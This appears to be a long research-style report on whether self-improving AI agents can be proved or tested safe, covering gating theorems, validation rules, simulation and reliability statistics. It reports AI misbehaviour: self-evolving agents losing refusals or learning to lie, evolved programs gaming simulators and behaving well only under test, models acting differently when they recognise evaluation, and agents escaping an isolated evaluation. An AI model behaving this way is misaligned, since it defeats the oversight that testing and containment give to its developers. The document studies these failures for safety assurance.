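Scrivens asks whether a gate can accept safe changes forever while keeping its total risk finite. Let $f_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th candidate if that candidate is unsafe, and $t_n$ the probability that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. The two requirements are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} f_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} t_n = \infty.$$

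The gate looks at some features of each candidate and decides whether to accept it. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap, so that any range of features that safe candidates can have also contains some unsafe ones. A gate can then reduce $f_n$ only by accepting a smaller range, which also excludes safe candidates. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, gives

$$t_n \le C f_n^{\,\beta},$$

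where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap and $\beta$ is less than 1.

For example, if the features of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, the inequality holds with $C = 2.72$ and $\beta = 2/3$. Suppose the developer allows $f_n = 0.01/n^2$, which adds up to about 0.016 over all candidates. The bounds on $t_n$ then add up to about 0.45, so even if every candidate were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average, however long it ran.

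The theorem covers risk allowances that shrink at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, provided the overlap is strong enough for that $p$. It does not cover some finite risk budgets, such as allowances proportional to $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, which shrink more slowly. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier may meet both requirements with these allowances.

Scrivens calculates the largest number of safe changes that any classifier could be expected to accept from a fixed number of candidates. With the same two bell curves and allowances adding up to 1, the maximum is about 9 out of 100 candidates, 33 out of 10,000 and 87 out of a million. This maximum keeps growing, but so slowly that the agent would almost stop changing.

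### The tests of 18 classifiers

Scrivens tested 18 classifier gates, including nearest-neighbour methods, random forests and neural networks, on the simulated robot with 240 parameters described earlier. Each gate used all 240 parameters, 13 summary features or both. About 19% of random changes to a safe version left it safe.

All 18 gates failed Scrivens's two requirements. One accepted 37% of unsafe candidates and 42% of safe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected every candidate after step 42. A deep network that was given all the parameters classified its training examples perfectly, but it accepted new unsafe candidates at about four-fifths the rate of new safe ones.

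These results show that the classifiers were poor at recognising unsafe versions. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because no finite experiment can measure an infinite sum. Most of the gates also used a fixed threshold, so their false acceptance rate stayed roughly constant. On any task where they made some mistakes, the sum of those rates would grow without limit. In a separate test with artificial data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe candidates and 18.5% of unsafe ones. Scrivens counts this as a failure for the same reason.

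### Is verification really different?

Scrivens concludes that gates for self-improving systems should use verification instead of classification. The main example is the ball verifier described earlier, which accepts only versions whose parameters are close to those of a safe version.

But this gate is also a yes-or-no rule applied to a candidate's parameters. The theorem does not cover it because the overlap assumption rules out any region with safe versions and no unsafe ones, and the ball is such a region. In Scrivens's model every version is either safe or unsafe, so there is no overlap for a gate that uses all the parameters, though working out which versions are safe is still difficult. Overlap arises when the gate receives an incomplete description, such as the 13 summary features. The theorem therefore limits gates with too little information about each candidate, whether or not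 they are called classifiers. Scrivens lists a similar exception for systems that restrict changes in advance to a region already verified as safe.

The experiments also gave the two kinds of gate different tasks. The classifiers judged random changes with a typical size of 0.01 per parameter. Over 240 parameters, the typical length of a change is $0.01 \times \sqrt{240}$, or about 0.155, which is 21 times the ball's radius of 0.0073. When tested on changes of that size, the ball verifier accepted none, safe or unsafe.

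Its best-known result, 500 acceptances out of 500 with no unsafe version, came from changes about 30 times smaller. A gate that accepted everything would have had the same record. The ball verifier gives a reason to expect a candidate to be safe before anyone tests it, if the verifier's limit on how strongly behaviour responds to the parameters is correct. But the experiments do not show that it outperforms a classifier on the same changes.

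A coding agent that rewrites its tools is even less like the systems in these experiments. The theorem covers continuous parameters, and Scrivens leaves discrete changes, such as code edits, to future work. The argument would still apply if a gate received only a rough description of each edit, and safe and unsafe edits often had the same description.

### Why more tests per candidate can escape the theorem

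Wu and colleagues' statistical gate can keep accepting a fixed share of sufficiently large improvements, even though its error allowances shrink roughly as $1/k^2$, which seems to contradict Scrivens's theorem because that rate is well within the theorem's range. The gate can do this because it runs more tests on later candidates.

Scrivens's theorem assumes that the quality of the information about each candidate stays constant or, in an extended version, below a fixed limit. Suppose safe candidates pass a test 55% of the time and unsafe ones 50%. One test result has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the two groups are 0.1 standard deviations apart. Averaging $n$ independent tests reduces the variation, which increases the separation to $0.1\sqrt{n}$. The table uses the bell-curve approximation to show what the best classifier could do if it may accept at most one unsafe candidate in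 a million.

| Tests per candidate | Separation, in standard deviations | Safe candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.009% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 60% |
| 3,600 | 6 | 89% |

The required number of tests grows slowly as the allowance shrinks. Accepting half of the safe candidates takes about 2,300 tests per candidate when the allowance is one in a million, and about 4,900 when it is one in a trillion. A developer can therefore keep reducing the allowance and still accept an unlimited number of safe changes, if she can supply the tests.

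One of Scrivens's experiments fits this explanation. Two gates accepted many unsafe versions when they ran only short simulations of each candidate. When they could run the full safety simulation, they accepted no unsafe versions in 200 steps and still accepted safe ones. A gate with a different criterion kept accepting unsafe versions even with the full simulation, so more information helps only if the gate's criterion uses it well.

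The escape requires a real gap between safe and unsafe candidates. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 tasks, no practical number of tests will separate a candidate just below the limit from one just above it. The gate has to reject both, and it can keep accepting changes only if the agent also proposes candidates that are clearly safe. The tests must also be able to reveal the harm. If the coding agent deletes files only when a bug report contains a certain path, a million tests without such a report will not help distinguish it from a safe agent.

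### A ceiling created by the validation rule

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) studies agents that keep their language model fixed and change the prompts, code and tools around it. These agents often learn from tasks they failed, and a change meant to fix those failures may worsen their performance on tasks they already do well. The theory therefore treats a change's effects on the two kinds of task separately.

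Let $J$ be the agent's average score, between 0 and 1, and $Z$ the share of its attempts that fail. Let $L$ be the amount a change adds to the average score through previously failed tasks. Let $D$ be the average size of the change in score, up or down, on tasks the agent already handles. Then

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; L - (1-Z)D.$$

If the agent fails 10% of the time and $D$ is at most 0.05, the loss is at most $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$. The change is certain to help if $L$ exceeds 0.045. Failed tasks make up a tenth of the total, so this requires their scores to rise by more than 0.45 on average, which is roughly equivalent to fixing almost half of them.

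Cai and colleagues turn this condition into a validation rule with a limit $\delta$ on the measured value of $D$ and a combined allowance $\varepsilon$ for measurement error. The rule can approve an improvement only while

$$J < 1 - (1-Z)\delta - \varepsilon.$$

With $Z = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the ceiling is $1 - 0.045 - 0.03 = 0.925$. An agent at this level can gain at most 0.075. The rule sets aside 0.045 for possible damage and 0.03 for measurement error, which uses up the entire possible gain. It would have to reject even a perfect successor. (An agent that fails 10% of the time can average more than 0.9 if failed attempts earn partial credit.)

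The rule sets this ceiling, which may be well below what the agent could achieve. Cai and colleagues offer another rule that measures how much each candidate loses on the tasks the agent already handles, instead of assuming the full permitted change. It can approve a harmless improvement above the old ceiling. But its measurement error still has to shrink as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains become smaller.

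The paper proves that, for any validation method, the expected number of test runs must in the worst case at least double each time the remaining gap to a perfect score halves. With the paper's own method, each halving roughly quadruples both the number of tasks that suffices and the number of runs on each task, so the total number of runs grows about sixteenfold.

A strict rule can also reject many useful changes long before the ceiling is reached. In an experiment on data-science programming, Cai and colleagues generated 288 changes. The original validation, which used 48 tasks in each setting, approved only two of them. On repeated testing, between 26% and 39% of the changes appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent generated them.

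Cai and colleagues call their first rule Two-Gate, the name Wang and colleagues use for a different rule. Wang and colleagues require a lower validation error and a cap on capacity. Cai and colleagues require a gain on failed tasks and a limit on changes elsewhere, so an agent can pass their rule with no cap on its capacity.

### A good first update guarantees nothing about the next

Cai and colleagues' Proposition 22 concerns what can be inferred about later updates from an agent's first update. The proof uses four equally common tasks. The initial agent solves only task 4. Its first update lets it also solve task 1, so its score rises from 25% to 50% and the gate correctly accepts the update.

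Two futures are compatible with everything observed so far. In one, the agent's next change lets it also solve the second task, which raises the score to 75%. In the other, no later change has any effect, so the score stays at 50%. The first agent, the first change, all the test results and the second agent are the same in both cases. The futures differ only in how the agent behaves with code that nobody has run yet, so no analysis of the first update can distinguish them.

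The proposition concerns missed opportunities for improvement, but a small change extends it to safety. Suppose the next update instead makes the agent delete its users' files. The evidence from the first update would again be identical. A gate might still catch the harmful version by testing it, but the earlier success is no reason to skip that test. To draw conclusions about later versions from the start, a developer needs an assumption that connects the versions, such as an invariant.

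### What remains possible

Together, these results show that thorough testing of version 1 and a fixed evidence requirement for each change cannot support a guarantee for an agent that improves itself indefinitely. More capacity requires more data, smaller error allowances require more tests, and smaller gains require more precise measurement. Evidence about version 1 cannot replace the additional data, tests or precision.

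Both Two-Gate rules also have a simpler limit. If the score cannot exceed 100% and each accepted change must add at least one percentage point, an agent that starts at 60% can change at most 40 times. To continue, it must accept ever smaller gains or take on harder tasks. Harder tasks change the operating domain, so the old safety claim no longer covers what the agent does.

A limited series of changes is much easier to justify. Suppose a developer wants to allow nineteen changes, up to version 20, with a total risk allowance of 5%. With a separation of one standard deviation, the best classifier would accept at most 0.7 safe changes on average. Running 25 times as many tests per candidate increases the separation to five standard deviations and raises that limit to about 18.7.

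It is also still possible to prove in advance that every change within a restricted set is safe. For the coding agent, a fixed check on file paths could cover every version, and a growing number of tests could cover harms that the check cannot express. Those tests cannot come from real use before release, and they help only if they include the conditions that trigger the harm.

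## What simulation can and cannot show

A simulation for the coding agent might use a copy of a company's repository on an isolated computer, with invented bug reports, a fake payment service and a second language model that plays the customer. The developer can let the agent make all nineteen updates there in a week and examine version 20 before any customer uses version 2.

Car makers turned to simulation for similar reasons. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) recommended simulated tests of whole systems because the code reviews required by the car industry's safety standard do not work for neural networks. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) cites an estimate that a highly automated car would have to drive at least 6.62 billion test kilometres to guarantee its safety. Esen and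 Liao instead built a virtual car park to test a self-parking car.

### Three ways a simulation can mislead

The simulator's code may contain an error. Suppose it is meant to count the files that the agent changes outside its repository, but it records only changes made with the agent's editing tool. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, the count stays at zero. The developer can find this error without knowing anything about real users, by making forbidden changes herself in every way she can think of and checking the count.

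A simulator's code may be correct and still misrepresent the real world. Real repositories contain ten-year-old scripts, links that lead elsewhere and files that a colleague is editing at that moment, and a tidy copy may have none of these. Esen and Liao used images from one simulator both to train and to test a car's pedestrian detector. A flaw in how the simulator draws people could therefore affect training and testing in the same way, and the test would not reveal it. When an animal appeared in the car park, the detector usually missed it because its training images had contained no animals, a failure that a test with only people and cars would not have revealed.

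The agent may also behave differently in the simulation than it would outside. A language model reads file names, dates and messages, and any of these can indicate that the customer is invented. This is rarely a concern with a bridge or a brake, which responds to the forces on it whether or not they are part of a test. Neither checking the simulator's code nor comparing its files with real ones will reveal this difference in the agent's behavior.

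### Why agreement with observations is not proof

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of an open system. By "verify" they meant establish that the model is true, a much stronger standard than meeting a specification. They were writing about natural systems such as groundwater, but the argument applies to any system that outside influences can affect in ways the model leaves out.

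Conclusions about a closed system, such as a puzzle with fixed rules, can be certain because all the relevant facts are available. Someone modelling an open system never has all the facts and fills the gaps with assumptions. Even if the model's predictions are right, the model may still be wrong, because a different model could have made the same predictions, or two errors in the model could have cancelled out. Agreement with observations therefore confirms a model only partly.

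Cancelling errors are especially troublesome when the agent changes. Suppose the simulated repositories contain too few symbolic links, which makes accidental overwrites too rare, while the simulated customers write unusually vague bug reports, which makes overwrites too common. Version 1 might then overwrite files equally often in the simulation and in a supervised trial, so comparing the two would not reveal either error. If version 8 learns to ask customers for clarification, the vague reports no longer matter, and the simulation underestimates the danger.

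### Judging a simulator for one stated use

Engineers can accept all of this and still use simulations, because they usually need to know only whether a model is good enough for a particular decision. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers built V&V 40, its 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices, around that question. The standard requires more evidence the more a decision depends on the model and the worse the consequences of a mistake would be.

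For the coding agent, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. **State the question.** Will any version up to version 20 overwrite a file outside its repository in more than 1 task in 10,000?
2. **State what the simulation is for.** It will run the agent through nineteen updates in copied Python repositories and count such files. The developer will use the result to decide whether the agent may have shell access.
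3. **Assess the risk of relying on it.** If a proved path check also blocks these writes, a misleading simulation does limited damage. If the simulation is the only evidence, an error in it could cost a customer a database.
4. **Set the standard in advance.** The developer might require the counter to catch every planted violation, and require version 1 to make tool errors about as often in the simulation as on real work.
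5. **Collect the evidence.** She plants the violations, then compares simulated runs with records of real ones.
6. **Decide whether it is enough for this use.** If not, she can improve the simulator, find other evidence or withhold shell access.

The fifth step is the hardest before release, because there are no records of the agent in real use. The developer can compare the simulation with an older agent that has fixed parts, or with programmers who use the same tools. She then has to argue that what holds for them also holds for version 20.

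The first edition of NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009 (2008), rates a simulation separately on eight factors, including the quality of its inputs, its agreement with observations and its record in earlier use. Decision-makers can therefore see when a simulator has excellent code but no record. NASA developed the standard after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers had estimated the damage from a piece of foam with a model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. A simulator that predicts the behaviour of an agent's first version well may be just as unreliable after the agent has rewritten its tools.

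### One failure and ten thousand successes

A developer might claim that no version of an agent up to version 20 will ever overwrite a file outside its repository. The claim is false if version 14 does so even once in simulation, under conditions within the operating domain. If versions 1 to 20 complete 10,000 simulated tasks without doing so, the claim may still be false, because the next task could contain a bug report that triggers an overwrite.

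A simulated failure could be an artefact of the simulation, for example if the fake file system returned the wrong path. The developer can check by reading the log and repeating the same steps on a real computer with disposable files, but this does not help with tasks she never simulated.

The asymmetry is weaker for a claim that permits some failures. One overwrite in 10,000 tasks doesn't refute a limit of 1 in 10,000, and statistics can determine how many trials are needed to support such a limit. The asymmetry is also weaker for repairs. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful route is enough to establish an attack, but a repair has to deal with every place where the bad influence could become active again.

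Developers therefore often use simulators to search for failures instead of sampling ordinary cases. Esen and Liao describe a program that scores each simulated drive, for instance by how close the car came to a pedestrian, and makes the most dangerous scenarios worse. The search finds faults that random driving might miss, but the share of its scenarios that end in a collision is not an estimate of how often the car would hit someone in a real car park.

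### Agents that became less safe in simulation

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, a decline it calls misevolution. It covered systems that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Most of the experiments compared a system's responses to dangerous requests before and after it had improved at ordinary work. The researchers either let the system improve themselves or used one that its developers had already let improve.

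| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on problems it invents | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen | Completes unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
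| Workflow | AFlow, which rearranges the steps of a coding system | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

SE-Agent worked on 50 software problems for three rounds. When Shao and colleagues then put its notes into the prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, even though its weights had not changed. AFlow's new workflow generated three answers and combined them in a step that favoured detailed answers. The workflow looks harmless, but the most detailed answer to a request for malicious code is often the most harmful.

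In the tool experiments, an agent first did a harmless task, such as extracting files from an archive, and could save the tool it wrote. It then received a similar task in which a carelessly written tool would be dangerous, for example because the archive contained a file path leading outside the chosen folder. Across 25 cases and eight language models, the agents acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The 76% given in the paper's introduction is the result for the worst model.

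Simple warnings only partly restored SE-Agent's refusal rate. Prompting it to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised the rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Where the SEAgent figure comes from

Shao and colleagues measured the rise from 39.5% to 55.3% themselves and report it in an appendix. They compared the weights that SEAgent's developers released with the model from which training had started. They tested both on 140 tasks in ten categories from RiOSWorld, a set of 492 risky computer tasks. Fixed rules determined whether the agent had completed the unsafe action.

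Results worsened in eight categories, stayed the same in one and improved in one. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

The rise from 39.5% to 55.3% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 140 tasks each time, and treating the two sets of runs as independent, a rough 95% interval for the rise is 4 to 27 percentage points. Neither percentage matches a whole number of tasks out of 140, which suggests that the researchers did not score every task both times.

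An agent that gets better at operating a computer may complete more unsafe tasks because it completes more tasks of every kind. Greater skill cannot be the whole explanation, since a separate measure of whether the agent intended the unsafe action also worsened in most categories. The original agent refused some harmful instructions outright, including a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, which the trained agent began to carry out.

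### Later experiments

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked an agent's safety over a long period of self-change. Several teams have since built experiments of this kind. The three below test for the same effect as Shao and colleagues' experiments, but in other systems, so none is an exact replication.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested seven language models on three safety benchmarks before and after they collected experience from harmless tasks only. The success rate of harmful requests rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points in all 21 combinations. The study also tested whether a longer prompt might itself make a model less careful, a possibility the SE-Agent result left open. With GPT-4o, harmful requests on one benchmark succeeded 37% of the time without experience and 51% with it. The rate was 38% when the researchers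 replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, so the content of the experience caused most of the rise.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated personal assistant access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. One copy could change its instructions, memory or tools during ordinary tasks, while a paired copy could not. In the final tests, the changing agent failed 316 of 720 safety checks and the unchanging one failed none. These figures overstate the difference, because the researchers' program had searched for tests that the changing agent would fail and the other would pass. Across all the tests the program tried, the changing agent failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanging one failed 833 of 3,435 (24%). This smaller gap is the better guide, although it too comes from a search for failures.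 Das and colleagues warn that the cases they found may not be representative.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tracked written procedures, called skills, from the task that produced them to later tasks. They erased everything else between tasks, so any lasting change had to come from the saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills. In 15 of them, the harm carried over to harmless tasks in a new session. But half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so the experiment shows what can happen when an attacker has frequent access, not how an agent develops when its tasks are legitimate.

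### From one loop to another

These experiments refute the general claim that an agent stays safe if its original model is safe and its tasks are harmless. They also show that the effect does not depend on one model or one learning method. But they do not give a rate that a developer could apply to a different agent.

The test results vary too much to generalize across agents and types of change. In Mao and colleagues' study, six of the 21 combinations carried no harm into the new session. In Das and colleagues' tests, the failure rate was 61% with one language model and 30% with another. The agents also failed more often after changing their tools (56%) than after changing their memory (37%).

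Even the methods of self-improvement may not transfer from one setting to another. Jiang (2026) notes in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* that researchers develop and test each method in a single kind of setting and have not tested whether it works in others. An agent answering questions can sample many answers and learn from the most common one. A robot arm cannot do this, because there is no simple way to tell whether two sequences of movements are equivalent, and each attempt takes time and may break something. A safety result that depends on how the agent receives feedback may therefore apply only where that feedback is available.

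A developer can use the studies to decide what to test. If her agent saves successful procedures, she has good reason to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests afterward. One agent's test results do not show whether another agent is safe.

### The simulator has to supply a history

A simulator needs to present realistic situations to an agent with fixed parts, but an adaptive agent needs a realistic sequence of them, because what it encounters in one task affects how it handles later ones.

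A single experience can determine whether an agent stays safe. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds between a customer service agent and its customers, testing the agent every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Without that customer, the agent might have stayed safe for all 100 simulated rounds.

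The feedback has to be realistic too. One prompt in the paper's appendix instructs the language model playing the customer to give a high score only if the sales representative lies about the product. An agent that learns from such customers will probably learn to lie. The result shows that the agent's memory does not protect it from bad incentives, but it does not show how often real customers reward lies.

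The mix of tasks also affects the outcome. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, agents that remembered refusing harmful tasks lost less of their safety but also began to refuse harmless ones. A developer may therefore see too little caution when simulating only honest customers, or too much when simulating many attackers.

### Errors that grow with each update

Small errors in a simulator can also accumulate. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the failure rate of version $t$ in the simulation and the rate the agent would have reached after $t-1$ updates in real use. Suppose each update adds a new error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing difference by $a$. If the simulation starts out exactly right, then after $n$ updates the difference is

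$$\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{n-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.1 percentage points and nineteen updates, the result depends heavily on $a$:

| Effect of an update on the existing difference | $a$ | Difference at version 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it | 0.8 | 0.5 points |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1.0 | 1.9 points |
| Enlarges it | 1.2 | 15.5 points |

The difference could shrink if the agent regularly discards old lessons, or grow if each lesson influences which tasks the agent attempts next. Nobody knows $a$ for a new agent in advance, and it may not be constant, as the sudden collapse at round 60 shows. A developer can get some idea by running the simulation several times with slightly different customers and checking whether the resulting versions of the agent grow apart. This measures sensitivity to the changes she makes, but not to real-world features that every run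 omits.

Most of the experiments above also stop the agent from changing before the final safety test. Das and colleagues disable self-change, and Mao and colleagues allow no update after the new session begins. This makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, but the result applies to one snapshot of the agent, and a released agent would go on changing.

### Agents that learn the simulator

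An agent that improves in a simulation learns whatever earns a good score there, including things that are true only in the simulation. Suppose the developer restores all files after each task to prepare for the next. A coding agent deletes a file by mistake, finds it restored an hour later, and records in its memory that deleted files return. That lesson is correct inside the simulation, and the agent learned it without trying to cheat.

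Programs that evolve by trial and selection have exploited flaws in simulators for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from researchers. In one, a program had to stop a landing aircraft with as little force as possible. It evolved to apply a force too large for the simulator to store, which the simulator recorded as zero, so the program received a perfect score for a landing that would have killed the pilot.

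Correcting each fault in the simulator as it appears helps, but with further updates the agent may learn to exploit another. A second simulator, built by different people and used only for the final test, gives better protection. A trick that depends on a fault in the first will probably fail in the second, unless both have the same fault. If the agent learns from the second simulator, the developer will need a third for the final test.

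### Agents that recognise a test

In another case from the same collection, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made small self-copying programs copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Copying speeds still rose, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared. When he made the test inputs resemble the ordinary ones, programs emerged that used their faster code only at random, and some passed the test by luck.

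A gate that accepts versions that behave well in tests also accepts any that behave well only in tests. A program can pass this way without understanding that it is being tested. A self-evolving agent could do so through its memory, for example by noting that customers with a certain kind of invented name complain about deleted files.

Language models can also recognise tests from their content. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to tell tests from deployment.

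A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it affects behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. A low failure rate in an obvious simulation may therefore be too optimistic. The developer can make the simulation more realistic and check whether failures become more common as the signs of a test disappear. If they do, even the most realistic version may underestimate the failure rate in deployment.

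Testing an agent in isolation also assumes that the isolation will hold. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated the incident in August, and Chen and colleagues cite it without attributing it to self-evolution. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

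### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States has long relied on simulation for its nuclear weapons, on which it has run no full explosive tests since September 1992. Each year since the mid-1990s, the directors of its three weapons laboratories have assessed whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume such tests.

The policy has recently become less certain. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would involve other parts of the weapons, without a nuclear explosion.

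The laboratories' simulations have three main kinds of support. The first is the record of more than 1,000 past explosions, which scientists use to check their programs. A program that cannot reproduce an old measurement needs correction.

Experiments on parts of the weapon provide new data. Scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, take X-ray images of mock weapons as they implode, and use lasers to create some of the extreme conditions of an explosion. They also studied ageing by adding a faster-decaying form of plutonium to speed it up. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in *Pit Lifetime* (2006) that the plutonium in most of the weapon types it considered would last at least 100 years.

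The laboratories also calculate margins. Suppose one stage of a weapon must release 100 units of energy to set off the next, and the model predicts 130, give or take 15. The margin is 30, twice the uncertainty, so the model could be somewhat wrong without changing the conclusion. If the uncertainty were 40, the same prediction would offer little reassurance.

| Support for the simulation | Nuclear weapon | Coding agent at version 20 |
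|---|---|---|
| Past full tests | Explosions of the same or closely related designs | None of this version, and none of any version before release |
| Tests of parts | Experiments on the materials and components in the weapon | Tests of individual tools, which may become dangerous in combination |
| Theory linking the parts to the whole | Well-established physics, with some remaining gaps | No comparable theory of how a new tool or memory changes behaviour |
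| Margin | A measurable distance from a known threshold | Available for a few quantities, but one changed character in a file path can cause a failure |
| Change over time | Slow ageing and repairs that engineers choose | Frequent changes that the agent chooses |

Even for weapons, the support for simulation weakens as the design moves away from what scientists tested. Every replacement part that differs from the original adds to that distance, so the laboratories have reason to keep changes small. The developer of the coding agent could likewise limit how much the agent may change between thorough tests. She could also record the simulator's predictions for version 5 before testing that version in a more realistic setting, and do the same for later versions. This would build a track record for the simulator, although until release it would consist entirely of comparisons with other artificial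 settings.

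## What failure-free trials show about rare harm and later versions

Suppose the coding agent completes 30,000 test tasks without overwriting a file outside its repository. That is just enough to support the failure rate in the example safety claim, at most 1 task in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but only for the version that did the tasks.

### From a clean record to a limit

If each task fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ tasks succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The developer can rule out any $p$ that would have made a clean record very unlikely, and 95% confidence sets the cutoff at 5%. The highest failure rate she cannot rule out satisfies

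$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from taking logarithms, since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. With 30,000 tasks, the limit is 0.0001.

An agent above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, but this does not mean that the tested agent has a 95% probability of being within the limit.

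A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so 30,000 tasks would then support only 1 failure in about 6,300. The developer can't repair the fault and keep counting from where she was. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

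The bound also assumes that the tasks represent real use, which is hard to establish in a simulation, and that the test detects every failure. If the program that counts overwrites misses a fifth of them, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000.

The other assumption is that the trials are independent. If the developer draws 100 tasks from each of 300 repositories, and failure depends mainly on the repository, her 30,000 trials count as closer to 300, which gives a limit of about 1%. An agent that keeps its memory between tasks creates a similar problem, because one bad lesson can affect every later task. Restoring the same saved copy before each task removes this dependence, but the result then applies only to that copy.

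### Limits that testing cannot reach

| Claimed limit | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 overwrite in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks | About 2 days on 100 computers, at 10 minutes a task |
| 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years with one copy, or 34 years with 10,000 |

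The second row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they match the 2013 death rate of American drivers. Estimating such a death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year estimate "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone could show before allowing mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass use. Jones's objection is stronger for software, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent on isolated computers before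 release.

The limit of one failure in a billion hours comes from civil aviation, where it applies to catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this strict limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also calculate that someone who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and has no other evidence, should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

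In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli examined three ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers remove faults. Returns diminish because frequent faults tend to appear first and the remaining ones take ever longer to find. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, nearly 12 times as much testing of a military-style command system lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet an aviation requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

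Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail on the same run only about 3 times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are. A developer who has several language models review each of an agent's commands faces the same problem, because models with similar training may overlook the same danger.

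Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test much faster than it runs. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation standard takes about 1.3 years instead of more than a million.

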